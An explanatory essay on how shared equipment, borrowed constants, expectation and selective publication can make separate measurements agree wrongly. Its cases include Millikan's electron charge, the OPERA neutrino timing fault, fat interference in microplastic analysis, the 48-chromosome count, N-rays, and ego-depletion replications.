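The charge on a mole of ions is the Faraday constant, F. Chemists measure it by passing a known current through a solution for a known time and weighing the silver that collects on an electrode. Since a mole contains N ions, each with one unit of charge, F = Ne, and so:

e = F/N

This gives the electron's charge without oil drops or air, provided that N is not derived from Millikan's e. X-rays made that possible. The atoms in a crystal such as rock salt form a regular lattice. The spacing of the lattice determines the volume that each pair of atoms takes up, and dividing the volume of a mole of salt by that volume gives N.

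Measuring the spacing of atoms in a crystal with X-rays requires knowing the X-rays' wavelength. Physicists had usually calculated wavelengths from the spacing of a crystal, the spacing from Avogadro's number, and Avogadro's number from Millikan's value for the electron's charge, e. Using those wavelengths to calculate e would therefore have returned Millikan's value. In the late 1920s, physicists avoided this circularity by measuring the wavelengths directly, reflecting X-rays off gratings, which are plates with finely ruled lines a known distance apart. The discrepancy they were looking for was tiny, because Avogadro's number depends on the cube of the spacing, so an error of 0.6 percent in e corresponds to only 0.2 percent in the wavelength.

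By 1931 this route had given 1.603. The history that NIST reproduces calls the discrepancy with Millikan's value disturbing. *The Charge of the Electron*, a 1935 review quoted by DavePhD on the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, describes two rival values that differed by more than 7 parts in 1,000. The reviewer remarked that their ratio was almost exactly 136/137, a "celebrated and possibly significant" figure, so a deeper theoretical explanation still seemed possible.

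Physicists could not tell from the disagreement alone which value was wrong. The X-ray value was also open to doubt, because gratings can have flaws and the crystals might not have been as perfect as the calculation assumed. New measurements of the viscosity of air settled the matter. They showed that the viscosity Millikan had used was wrong, and that the error was about the right size and in the right direction to explain the disagreement. When physicists put the better viscosity into Millikan's data, the result agreed with the X-ray value, which showed that his timings had been good.

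### Feynman's account of the later measurements

In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!*, the physicist Richard Feynman tells this history as a warning about self-deception. He says that the values after Millikan rose a little at a time until they settled at a higher number. His explanation is that physicists who got a result well above Millikan's looked for a reason why it might be wrong, and physicists who got one close to his didn't look so hard. Feynman gives no citation. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) tests the story by collecting the published values. These are its measurements from 1913 to 1937, leaving out reviews and Millikan's 1917 paper, which repeated his earlier figure:

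| Year | Physicist | Method | Charge (10⁻¹⁹ coulomb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.6028 ± 0.0008 |
| 1935 | Söderman | X-rays | 1.6030 ± 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 ± 0.0002 |
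| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops, new viscosity | 1.6071 ± 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 |
| 1937 | von Friesen | Electron diffraction | 1.5998 ± 0.0017 |

The first three X-ray values, from 1928, 1929 and 1931, fit the story because they climb from Millikan's number to the modern one. Wadlund's is the most suspicious. SciPython's data file lists 4.774, in the units of the time, for both him and Millikan, and his result is below today's value by more than four times its stated error. He may have stopped looking for mistakes once he had the expected answer, or he may have underestimated his error and been unlucky.

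The rest of the table fits Feynman's version badly. It has no measurements between 1917 and 1928, so hardly anyone could have deferred to Millikan in that decade. The historian Gerald Holton, quoted by APS Physics, says that other experiments did not improve on Millikan's precision until a decade later. The whole rise in the values then took place within three years. After 1931 the X-ray results fell slightly, and the next oil-drop measurement by new experimenters was even lower than Millikan's. SciPython finds only two results from other methods that look tied to Millikan's value, and the error bar of one of them reaches the modern value. DavePhD rejects Feynman's version outright, arguing that by 1929 physicists had published evidence against Millikan's value from a different technique.

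That may go a little too far. The 1935 review says that in 1929 physicists generally trusted Millikan's value to 1 part in 1,000, and it remarks on the authority of his work. A list of published values also can't show which results physicists threw away or how long they spent checking them, which is where Feynman located the problem. Other fields provide better evidence that scientists lean towards earlier values. In this case, though, the borrowed viscosity value would have kept oil-drop results too low even if nobody had respected Millikan. Anyone who honestly repeated his experiment using his viscosity value should have got about 1.592.

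### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

In 2011 a similar error came from a piece of hardware. OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, recorded neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, from a beam made at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The neutrinos travelled about 730 kilometres through rock. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, reported that they arrived 57.8 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. Light takes 2.4 million nanoseconds to make the trip, so the neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light by about 1 part in 42,000.

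The result was based on 15,223 neutrinos and was more than five times its combined uncertainty. Particle physicists announce a discovery only when chance would produce the result less than about 3 times in 10 million (Junk and Lyons, 2021, *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*). This is a very strict test for chance, but it doesn't protect against a bias the team hasn't thought of.

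The OPERA team had checked carefully for the biases it could think of. It knew the distance to within 20 centimetres, whereas the anomaly was equivalent to 17 metres. The Swiss and German metrology institutes had each calibrated the satellite link between the clocks at the two ends. The team also compared data from day and night and from different seasons and found no clear difference, but these comparisons could not reveal a fault that was present throughout.

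The method's obvious weakness was that nobody could tell which proton had produced a given neutrino. CERN made the neutrinos by firing protons at a graphite target in pulses 10,500 nanoseconds long, nearly 200 times the size of the anomaly. The team therefore compared the shape of the proton pulses with the spread of neutrino arrival times and calculated the time shift that best matched the two. A small error in the assumed pulse shape or in the statistics might have produced the whole anomaly.

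In October and November 2011 CERN sent a different beam, in bunches only 3 nanoseconds long and 524 nanoseconds apart, so the team could match each neutrino to its bunch and time it individually. The beam was about 60 times weaker, so the analysis had only 20 neutrinos, but they arrived 62.1 ± 3.7 nanoseconds early.

This was better than the identical rerun that Claveau imagined, and it ruled out several possible explanations. The anomaly was not a fluke, and it did not come from matching the pulse shapes. Adam and colleagues also point out that it could not come from the filtering of electronic noise in those shapes, or from anything that changed during a long pulse, such as the heating of the target. However, the new beam left the clocks, the cables and most of the electronics unchanged, so the repeat gave the same wrong answer with half the random error.

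The fault was in the cable that carried the time signal underground. A satellite clock on the surface sent a pulse every thousandth of a second down 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to OPERA's master clock. The trip took about 41,000 nanoseconds, and the team allowed for that delay. They had measured it in 2006 by sending signals both ways along the fibre, and in 2007 by carrying an atomic clock between the two ends. Both methods gave the same delay, which was correct at the time.

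In December 2011 the team measured the delay again and found it 73 nanoseconds longer. By mid-February 2012 it had traced the difference to an optical cable that was not plugged in properly. Less light reached the receiver, so its signal took longer to rise to the level that triggered the circuit. This unnoticed delay started the underground clock 73 nanoseconds late, so it stamped each neutrino with a time 73 nanoseconds too early.

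A second fault partly hid the effect of the first. The oscillator in the master clock ran fast by about 1 part in 8 million, which made some neutrinos appear up to 74 nanoseconds late, depending on when they arrived between two resets of the clock. With both faults corrected, the early arrival in the main data fell from 57.8 to 6.5 ± 7.4 nanoseconds, and the short-bunch result became −1.9 ± 3.7 nanoseconds. Both results are compatible with travel at the speed of light.

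The team still had to find out whether the cable had been loose during the experiment or had come loose afterwards. Some of the particles produced by cosmic rays cross the mountain almost horizontally and pass through OPERA and then LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. By comparing the times that the two detectors had recorded for the same particles over the years, physicists found that OPERA's clock had jumped by 73 ± 9 nanoseconds in about August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011. The data on the neutrinos' speed came from 2009 to 2011, so the fault had affected all of them.

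### What ICARUS shared with OPERA

Another experiment had already made the result hard to believe. ICARUS, a tank of liquid argon in the same underground laboratory, had recorded neutrinos from the same short bunches. In *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012) reported only seven of them, but their arrival time differed from that expected for light by 0.3 ± 4.9 nanoseconds, with a further uncertainty of 9.0 nanoseconds for possible bias. This ruled out an early arrival of 58 nanoseconds.

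ICARUS's seven neutrinos outweighed OPERA's 15,223 because ICARUS was a different detector, with its own electronics and its own connection to the surface. The ICARUS team had measured that connection's delay in December 2011. But the two experiments were only partly independent, because both used the same proton timing at CERN, the same satellite link and the same surface clock at Gran Sasso. Two CERN timing specialists also signed both papers. If ICARUS had also found its neutrinos 58 nanoseconds early, an error in the satellite link would have explained both results.

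Since ICARUS found no anomaly, the equipment it shared with OPERA made the comparison more useful. A fault in the shared equipment should have affected both experiments, so the mistake was probably in the parts that only OPERA used. If the experiments had shared nothing, their results would have disagreed just as clearly, but the mistake would have been much harder to locate.

ICARUS also tested OPERA's claim without timing the neutrinos, so a loose cable could not affect the result. Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow had argued that neutrinos moving faster than light should lose energy by giving off electron-positron pairs. Antonello and colleagues report finding no such pairs. If Cohen and Glashow were right, the neutrinos could not exceed the speed of light by more than about a thousandth of what OPERA had claimed.

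An earlier result from MINOS, an experiment in the United States, was too imprecise to confirm OPERA's, but could easily be mistaken for support. MINOS had measured neutrinos over a similar distance and found them faster than light by 5.1 ± 2.9 parts in 100,000, compared with OPERA's 2.4 parts in 100,000. The MINOS figure was less than twice its uncertainty, so it was also compatible with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light.

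In May 2012 OPERA ran again with an improved timing system and a short-bunch beam much like the one in the 2011 repeat, which had changed the beam but kept the faulty timing. With the timing corrected, the anomaly disappeared. A second paper, also called *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), puts the difference between the neutrinos' travel time and light's at 0.6 ± 0.4 (statistical) ± 3.0 (systematic) nanoseconds.

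### Plastic in the body, or fat

Physicists have explained the oil-drop and neutrino results. A dispute over plastic particles in human tissue is still unresolved, and it concerns a laboratory method that many teams use.

The method is pyrolysis–gas chromatography–mass spectrometry. The analyst digests a tissue sample with enzymes and other chemicals, filters out the remaining solids, and heats them without oxygen to around 600 °C, which breaks any plastic into small molecules. A gas chromatograph separates the molecules and a mass spectrometer identifies them. The analyst then works out which plastic they came from and estimates how much of it there was.

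This last step goes wrong if something else in the sample breaks into the same fragments. Polyethylene, the plastic used in carrier bags, is a long chain of carbon atoms with hydrogen attached, and heat cuts it into shorter chains of various lengths. Fats also contain long carbon chains. Rauert, Charlton and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Pyrolysis–Gas Chromatography–Mass Spectrometry for Nanoplastic and Microplastic Analysis*, explain that fats produce the same series of fragments, so fat left in a sample can register as polyethylene. Polyvinyl chloride (PVC) poses a different problem because it breaks into molecules that many other substances also produce.

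The method spread quickly after a first study of human blood. Rauert and colleagues list reports of plastics in thirteen kinds of human material, including placenta, semen, arterial plaque, bone marrow, testes and the jelly of the eye. If leftover fat accounts for the polyethylene in these reports, finding it in many tissues adds little evidence, since nearly all human tissue contains fat. Fattier organs would also seem to hold more plastic, so even a consistent pattern across organs could mislead.

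The usual precaution would not catch this error. Plastic from a laboratory's air and equipment can contaminate samples, so careful teams run a "blank" of purified water through every step and subtract whatever plastic they find in it. The blank contains no fat, so it can't reveal fat that looks like polyethylene.

Rauert and colleagues compared three ways of cleaning blood before analysis and tested the best one on blood from eight volunteers. It reduced the false polyethylene signal but did not remove it, and no other plastic rose above the detection limit. They also found that realistic detection limits in blood were up to 20 times higher than those calculated with pure water. They conclude that the method is not currently suitable for measuring polyethylene or PVC in biological samples. Several of them work at a centre for research on plastics and human health, so they had good reason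 to want a method that works. Their conclusion leaves open whether there is plastic in human blood. They think the method could plausibly detect some other plastics there, but only at concentrations close to its detection limits.

In *NIST Polymer Pyrolysis Search*, Erisman, Simón-Manso and Wallace (2026) report little success in reproducing the fat interference and suggest that it may depend on the settings of the experiment. They also describe new software that identifies plastics from a large set of fragments instead of one or two. As a stand-in for biological material, they mixed polyethylene into a protein powder that was a tenth fat. They chemically altered the fats before heating the mixture and could still identify the polyethylene.

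Rauert and colleagues drove off the more volatile substances at 300 °C and then heated the sample at 650 °C, whereas Erisman and colleagues mostly raised the temperature steadily from 100 to 800 °C. If this difference in heating explains the different results, some of the published reports may be sound and others not, and each laboratory would have to check by heating plastic-free fat in its own oven. Either way, the new software doesn't make the published amounts reliable. Erisman and colleagues set out to identify plastics and left measuring quantities for later, and if fat adds to the signal, a real trace of polyethylene could still look much larger than it is.

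Some teams now try to remove the fat first. The method in *Rapid and Sensitive Quantification of Nano- and Microplastics* washes dried tissue with hot solvents under pressure before the sample goes into the oven. A polyethylene signal that remained after this wash would be harder to blame on fat, provided the team had checked that the solvents removed enough of it. *Micro- and Nanoplastics in the Environment*, a 2026 review, still cites older reports of the technique's use on human arteries, semen and testicular tissue, and describes it as highly sensitive. New studies also use it, including *Plastic signatures in childhood*, which looks for plastics in the urine of primary school children in Cyprus. Urine normally contains very little fat, so polyethylene found there would be less open to this objection than polyethylene found in an artery.

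## Observers who expect the same answer

Teams that share no equipment, constants or samples may still have read the same textbook. If it gives a value for what they are measuring, they know what answer to expect, and that expectation can bias their results towards the textbook value even when everyone is honest. Feynman suspected that this happened to the physicists who measured the electron's charge after Millikan.

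What observers expect can affect what they see. After Galileo reported that Saturn had a large moon on either side, other astronomers drew two moons as well. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, cites a historian who attributes this to Galileo's report rather than to poor telescopes, and adds that most people today see a ring even in very blurred pictures. Clear readings leave less room for interpretation, but observers can still make errors when recording them. In 1978 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies that allowed him to check the notes of more than 300 observers, about 140,000 observations in all, against mechanical recordings. Jeng reports that roughly two-thirds of the recording errors favoured the observer's own hypothesis, whereas unbiased errors would have favoured it only half the time.

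Expectation also affects which results people check. The physicists Nichols and Hull made the first measurement of the pressure of light, and it agreed with Maxwell's theory to within 1 percent. Two physicists later found several mistakes in the calculations, including logarithms to the wrong base. With the mistakes corrected, the disagreement was 10 percent. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have looked harder if the mistakes had made the agreement worse. Checking results that look wrong more carefully than others is common, and even sensible when time is limited.

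### Corrections that stop at the expected answer

A new apparatus usually has several faults, which a team finds and corrects one at a time. The team can't know when it has found the last one, so it is tempted to stop looking when its result is close to the accepted value.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100, but the textbook says 90. Three teams build separate apparatus with unrelated faults, and each team stops looking for faults once its result is within 3 units of 90:

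| Team | First result | After one correction | After two corrections | Faults it never found | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 105 | 91 | | −6 and −3 | 91 |
| B | 81 | 89 | | −11 | 89 |
| C | 107 | 98 | 92 | −8 | 92 |

Every correction in the table removed a real fault, and any team that had made all of its corrections would have got 100. The teams' rough first results average 98, much closer to the true value than the published average of 91. A reader sees only that three teams with different equipment agree.

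These numbers were chosen to make the point, but the rule also has a strong effect when the errors are random. Suppose each team's total error is normally distributed and typically 10 units, and each round of checking replaces it with a fresh error of the same typical size. A team publishes as soon as its result is within 5 units of 90, or publishes its fifth result regardless. If every team had published its first result, 24 percent of the results would have fallen between 85 and 95. Under the rule, 75 percent do. The average published result settles at about 94, however many teams take part. The teams' faults are unrelated, but their results share a bias because they all used the same textbook value to decide when to stop checking.

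The stopping rule also makes agreement weaker evidence. If the true value must be either 90 or 100, and ten teams all get results between 85 and 95, the likelihood ratio in favour of 90 is about 100 when the teams publish their first results. It is only about 7 when they follow the rule, because results near 90 are then likely whichever value is true. A team could not follow the rule if it used blind analysis, as physicists do, because it would not see its result until it had finished making corrections.

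In 1915, Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, a number that relates its magnetism to its rotation. Their model predicted 1, and they reported 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. The physicist Segev BenZvi suggests in his lecture notes that they probably stopped correcting for biases when the result matched the prediction. The historian Peter Galison, whom Jeng cites, speculates that they corrected the errors that raised the number and left alone those that lowered it.

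Nobody can now check either suggestion, but another physicist's results also suggest that expectation played a part. At about the same time, the American Samuel Barnett independently got 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4. Other groups soon got results closer to 2, but de Haas's own next three were 1.2, 1.11 and 1.55.

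### Forty-eight chromosomes

Chromosomes, the threadlike structures that carry a cell's genes, are tiny and usually tangled together. Before 1923, guesses at the human number ranged from 8 to 64, according to the magazine Distillations. The American zoologist Theophilus Painter then counted them in dividing cells from testicular tissue and arrived at 48. Biologists accepted and appeared to confirm this number for about thirty years, although the correct number is 46.

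Painter's slides were poor enough to explain his own mistake. *Human Chromosomes*, a historical article, describes how an L-shaped thread under the microscope could be one bent chromosome or two straight ones. Tao-Chiuh Hsu, a cell biologist, later saw one of the slides, could make no sense of it, and was amazed that Painter had come so close.

Poor slides explain the thirty years of agreement less well. If biologists had only been struggling to see, some should have settled on 45 or 47 or 50. According to *Human Chromosomes*, the counts did sometimes suggest another number, but most cytologists expected 48 and almost always found it. An honest observer who counts 47 but believes the answer is 48 will look again at the L-shaped thread, and one who counts 46 can assume that two chromosomes were lost in preparing the slide. In 1955 the Swedish researcher Eva Hansen-Melander and two colleagues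 repeatedly counted 46 in liver cells from human embryos, and they suspended the study because they could not find the other two.

A fault in the slides could have produced a count of 48 every time, even if observers had not expected that number. If one pair of chromosomes always looked like four pieces, everyone would have counted two too many. Hsu's experience makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 1952, as Memorial University's *Human karyotypes* recounts, a technician in his laboratory accidentally washed some cells in distilled water instead of salt solution. The water made the cells swell, which separated the chromosomes. Hsu could see them far better than Painter had, but he still reported 48.

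Tjio and Levan (1956), in *The Chromosome Number of Man*, reported a count of 46 chromosomes. They squashed the cells gently to keep each cell's chromosomes together, which let them make exact counts in many cells from four embryos. In some cases they squashed a single cell with a needle while watching through the microscope, and saw that no chromosomes escaped. They needed this check because anyone who believed the number was 48 would have said that two had gone missing.

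Kottler (1974), in *From 48 to 46*, the standard history, attributes the episode to both technique and preconception. That seems right, in that bad slides made it possible to miscount and expectation led observers to the same wrong number. Better slides were necessary to correct the number but not sufficient, since Hsu had them and still counted 48. It is harder to say how much of the delay was due to expectation, because Hsu's slides may still have been less clear than Tjio and Levan's. The belief in 48 was certainly firm, and Rushton (2020), in *Counting human chromosomes before 1960*, describes how the new number surprised the biomedical world.

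### N-rays

Observers miscounted human chromosomes, which are real, but observers have also reported effects of something that does not exist. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he named N-rays after Nancy, the city where he worked. His main evidence was that a faint light became slightly brighter when the rays supposedly reached it, a change that observers judged by eye in a darkened room.

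Confirmations followed quickly. Jeng counts roughly 300 papers on N-rays between 1903 and 1906, in which about 100 scientists and doctors throughout France described the rays' properties in detail. Many other researchers could see nothing. N-rays do not exist, and Jeng points out that anyone who stares at a white surface in the dark for long enough will start to see spots and lines.

The American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory in 1904. In one experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, and the observer located the bright places by moving a faintly glowing strip across it. While the room was dark, Wood secretly removed the prism. The observer kept finding the bright places in the same positions. Wood published an account in *Nature* the same year.

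The hundred authors worked in separate laboratories, but they were all judging differences at the limit of human vision, and they all knew what they were supposed to see. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose that 70 percent of such observers would report a brightening if N-rays existed, and that 70 percent would report one if they didn't. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying the ratios for a hundred reports still gives 1. The authors were also not a fair sample of the people who had tried, because those who saw nothing had less to report.

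Wood's trick provided stronger evidence than all the papers because it made the observer's belief about the apparatus false. In every earlier experiment, people who expected a brightening at a certain place would have reported it there whether the cause was radiation or imagination. Once Wood had removed the prism, only imagination could explain where the observer saw bright places.

### Eighty years of the speed of light

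N-rays and chromosomes were both matters of judgment by eye. One might hope that precise measurements of a number would be safer. In 1986 Henrion and Fischhoff, in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, tested this by collecting published measurements of physical constants, with the uncertainties their authors had stated, and comparing them with later and better values. Their figures for the speed of light run from 1875 to 1958. As Jeng describes the graph, the results stay close to one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. There are two such jumps. These measurements come from either side of the later one:

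| Year | Physicist | Speed of light (km per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

Today's value is 299,792.458 km/s, and the first four results are all between 16 and 22 km/s too low. If their errors were unrelated and as large as stated, four results would agree this closely only about 1 percent of the time. Their agreement is a little less surprising than this figure suggests, since two of the results are Anderson's and Hüttel used a similar method.

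In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 km/s for the speed of light. In 1957 he noted that eight results from four different methods had agreed about twice as well as their stated errors predicted. He attributed this to investigators who, when their first results were far from the accepted value, searched for errors until the result came close to it and then stopped searching.

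The surveyor Carl Aslakson was using radar to measure distances on the ground, and his results disagreed with those from ordinary surveys. He trusted the accepted speed of light at first, so he rechecked his equipment and calculations, and only as a last resort worked out which speed would remove the disagreement. But he was checking his results against surveyed distances, which did not bias him towards the accepted speed.

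### Whether the teams only underestimated their errors

A less psychological explanation for the jumps is that the physicists underestimated their errors, as they certainly tended to do. Youden observes in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results nearly always differed by a large multiple of the errors they had calculated. He thought the calculated errors had very little to do with the real ones.

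Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, extended Henrion and Fischhoff's work to several sets of data from nuclear and particle physics, each typically covering several hundred quantities. He compared older measurements with newer ones at least four times as precise. If the stated errors had been right and normally distributed, about 1 older result in 370 would have been wrong by more than three times its stated error. On the curve he fitted to the physical data, the figure is about 1 in 10. In the one case he followed over time, the lifetime of the neutron, the measured values got closer to the true one, but the stated errors shrank just as fast, so they remained too small.

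The same explanation covers part of the speed-of-light case. Birge based the 1935 result's stated error of 6 on the spread of only the readings he had judged good. The spread of all the readings was about 13. If he had used that as the error, the result would have missed today's value by only 1.4 times its uncertainty, which is not unusual.

However, larger errors cannot explain why the results agreed so well. If each early team could easily have been wrong by 20 or 30 kilometres per second for its own reasons, it is even stranger that all their results were within 5 of one another. An ordinary fault shared by all the teams would explain the agreement, just as Millikan's viscosity value could affect anyone who used oil drops. But Michelson's group used a rotating mirror and the others timed the light electrically, so it is hard to think of a fault that would have lowered both sets of results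 by the same amount.

Comparing results from the same period is therefore a better test for shared expectation than comparing old results with new ones. Old results can be too far from the value physicists later accept either because teams understated their errors or because they expected a particular answer. But results from the same period will differ by more than their error bars allow if teams merely understated their separate errors, and may differ by less if the teams were aiming at the same expected value.

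By this test, Henrion and Fischhoff's clearest evidence that expectation affected results comes from a measurement whose right answer everyone knew. The National Bureau of Standards kept a standard for the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, and several experiments compared it with the ohm's theoretical definition. If all the calibrations were correct, the ratio should have been exactly one. Jeng reports that, given the stated errors, there was only a 1 in 200 chance of the results being so close to one. Henrion and Fischhoff found that results for the other constants they examined, which had no theoretical value to aim at, were instead too spread out.

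The 1-in-200 result matters because it appeared in the one case where the experimenters had an exact target. It would be weak evidence if it were simply the oddest of many, since chance would produce at least one such result among ten constants about 5 percent of the time. Some of the experimenters may also have overstated their margins of error, which would make honest results look too close together, but physicists seldom do this.

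The statistician Ronald Fisher calculated that only 3 in 100,000 repeats of Gregor Mendel's pea experiments would match the theoretical ratios as closely as Mendel's results did. Historians cited by Jeng suggest that Mendel may have sorted ambiguous peas in his theory's favour, or kept a running tally and stopped counting when the ratio looked right. Mendel's theory was correct, so a result can be biased towards what the observer expects and still be close to the truth. If he did either, the close match is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

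Evidence from larger collections of data is suggestive but harder to interpret. *Not Normal* (2016), which compares repeated measurements in several fields, finds that physics results agree better when they were published close together in time, and that medical results show no such pattern. BenZvi's *Physics 403* notes that some measurements of particle masses scatter around the previously published value instead of the average of all the results. Expectation would produce both patterns, but ordinary shared errors might too, because physicists working in the same decade tend to use the same techniques and borrowed constants.

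Understated errors make results look too scattered and expectation makes them look too close, so the two effects can cancel out and leave just the scatter that the error bars predict. *Not Normal* makes a related point about physics as a whole. Large disagreements are already more common than the stated errors imply, and they would probably be even more common without the influence of expectation.

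## Selective reporting: how a literature can agree on an effect that is not there

Teams that find an effect are more likely to publish, so a literature can be biased even if every team collected and analysed its data properly. The published studies share this bias even if they were done independently, because they were all selected in the same way.

### The significance filter

Suppose psychologists compare two groups of 20 people. They usually express the result as a standardised difference, d, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If d is 0.64, about 74 percent of the higher-scoring group score above the average of the lower-scoring group. Researchers call a result statistically significant if a difference at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, would turn up less than 5 percent of the time when there is no real effect.

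The usual test works with a number called t, and Francis (2012), in *Replication, statistical consistency, and publication bias*, gives the formula that converts it to d. For two groups of n people each:

d = t × √(2/n)

With 20 people per group, t must be at least 2.02 to be significant, so d must be at least 2.02 × √(2/20), or 0.64.

Now suppose that 1,000 teams run this experiment on an effect that doesn't exist. Chance gives about 50 of them a significant result, 25 in the direction they predicted. If only those 25 publish, every paper on the subject reports an effect of at least 0.64, and the average is 0.77. Someone who pooled the papers in the usual way would get a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.64 to 0.90, although the true value is zero. Larger studies exaggerate less, but they still exaggerate:

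| People per group | Smallest significant d | Average significant d when there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.07 | 1.33 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 250 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The 25 papers also agree more closely than unselected studies would. With 20 people per group, chance makes d vary by about 0.32 from one study to the next. The significant results vary by only 0.13, because none can fall below 0.64.

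The filter also exaggerates real effects. If the true difference is 0.2, the significant studies with 20 people per group report an average difference of about 0.8, almost the same as if the true difference were zero. A reader who sees only the published results can hardly tell a small effect from none.

If researchers selected only by leaving whole studies unpublished, 25 false successes would require 975 teams that kept quiet, and few subjects have that many researchers. But researchers can also select within a study. A team that measures five unrelated outcomes and writes up the best one has a 12 percent chance of a significant result in the predicted direction, instead of 2.5 percent, so about one team in eight would have something to publish. Splitting a budget across several small studies also raises the chance of a false success. In a discussion on the website Retraction Watch, a commenter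 cites work by Marjan Bakker and colleagues on a researcher who can afford 100 participants. If there is no effect, one study of 100 people has a 5 percent chance of a significant result, whereas five studies of 20 have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one.

### Replications that pass through the same filter

Replication is supposed to correct such errors, but it can't if journals and authors select the replications in the same way. *The replication paradox*, by Michèle Nuijten and three colleagues, showed that adding published replications can even make an estimate worse.

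Suppose there is no effect, and a study with 100 people per group passes the filter. On average, it reports an effect of 0.33, as in the table above. Then a team publishes a significant replication with 20 people per group, which on average reports 0.77. Weighting the two by size gives 0.41, which is further from the true value of zero than the first study's estimate. Yet most of the researchers who answered a questionnaire from Nuijten and colleagues expected a large study and a small one together to be more accurate than the large one alone.

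Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science, which organises replication projects, told Retraction Watch that the problem here is publication bias, not replication. He is right, and this also explains why Nuijten and colleagues recommend running and combining only studies large enough to detect the effect reliably. The results of such studies would almost certainly be significant anyway, so selecting for significance adds little bias.

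Commenters on the site also objected that the bias might run the other way, because a failed replication of a famous result makes a better headline than a successful one. Epidemiologists have described this happening in genetics. Another commenter replied that few published psychology studies call themselves replications. Most repeats appear inside papers that report several experiments, usually as conceptual replications, and those papers contain too many successes.

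Conceptual replications are especially prone to selective reporting because their failures are easy to excuse. If a team repeats an experiment exactly and finds nothing, the result clearly counts against the original finding. A team that has changed the task can instead blame the new task, leave the data unpublished and try another. Yet if the new task succeeds, the result seems to show that the effect is general.

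In 2016 the psychologist Richard Kunert tested whether findings that had been conceptually replicated within their original paper were more likely to replicate in other laboratories. He used data from the large psychology project in which 36 percent of the repeats were significant. If findings fail elsewhere because they depend on unnoticed details of the setting, those already obtained in several ways should replicate more often, whereas if the internal successes come from selective reporting, they should make no difference. Kunert found no relation between internal replication and independent success. The project had only about 100 findings, so he could have missed a modest benefit, but the result does not support the common practice of trusting a paper more because it contains several experiments.

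### Ego depletion

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so people who have just used some of it have less left. They called this state ego depletion. *Self-reports from behind the scenes* describes the standard experiment, which has two tasks. Half the participants start with a task that needs self-control, such as hiding their emotions during an upsetting film, while the other half just watch the film. Everyone then does the same second task, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. If the theory is right, the people who hid their emotions should do worse on the second task.

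In *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*, the psychologist Martin Hagger recalls that he wanted to use the effect in his own research, but his laboratory had trouble replicating it. Many other laboratories had published successes, so he and a colleague decided to pool the published experiments. *Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (Hagger, Wood and colleagues, 2010) combined 198 tests from 83 studies and found an average effect of 0.62.

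That is close to the smallest significant effect for two groups of 20, and many of the experiments were about that size. The individual studies, listed in an appendix called *Ego Depletion and Self-Control*, show the pattern the filter would produce. Two experiments with 16 participants reported effects of 1.41 and 3.02, while one with 160 participants reported 0.11 and one with 501 reported 0.18. There are exceptions, such as an effect of 1.16 in a study of 108 people. Small experiments might also have larger effects without selective reporting, for example because researchers can supervise a demanding task more closely with fewer participants. But Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, found very strong signs of publication bias in the same data, and after they corrected for it, the effect was no different from zero.

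Statistical corrections depend on assumptions about why studies are missing, so a new experiment that counted every result was a better test. In 2016 Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis published one with 23 laboratories and 2,141 participants. The laboratories had committed in advance to one procedure and analysis, a practice known as preregistration, and the effect across all their results was 0.04.

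Defenders of the theory answered that the task was wrong. In the usual version, participants build a habit by crossing out every letter e on a page, then must resist it when the rules become more complicated. Baumeister and Vohs (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, objected that the new computerised version left out the habit-building step, so participants had no impulse to control. They added that participants had found the task very frustrating but not tiring. Dang (2016), in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, criticised the task on similar grounds. In a reanalysis that Baumeister and Vohs cite, he found that participants in the depletion group who felt more tired did worse. That comparison is weak evidence, because people who tire easily may do worse on any second task.

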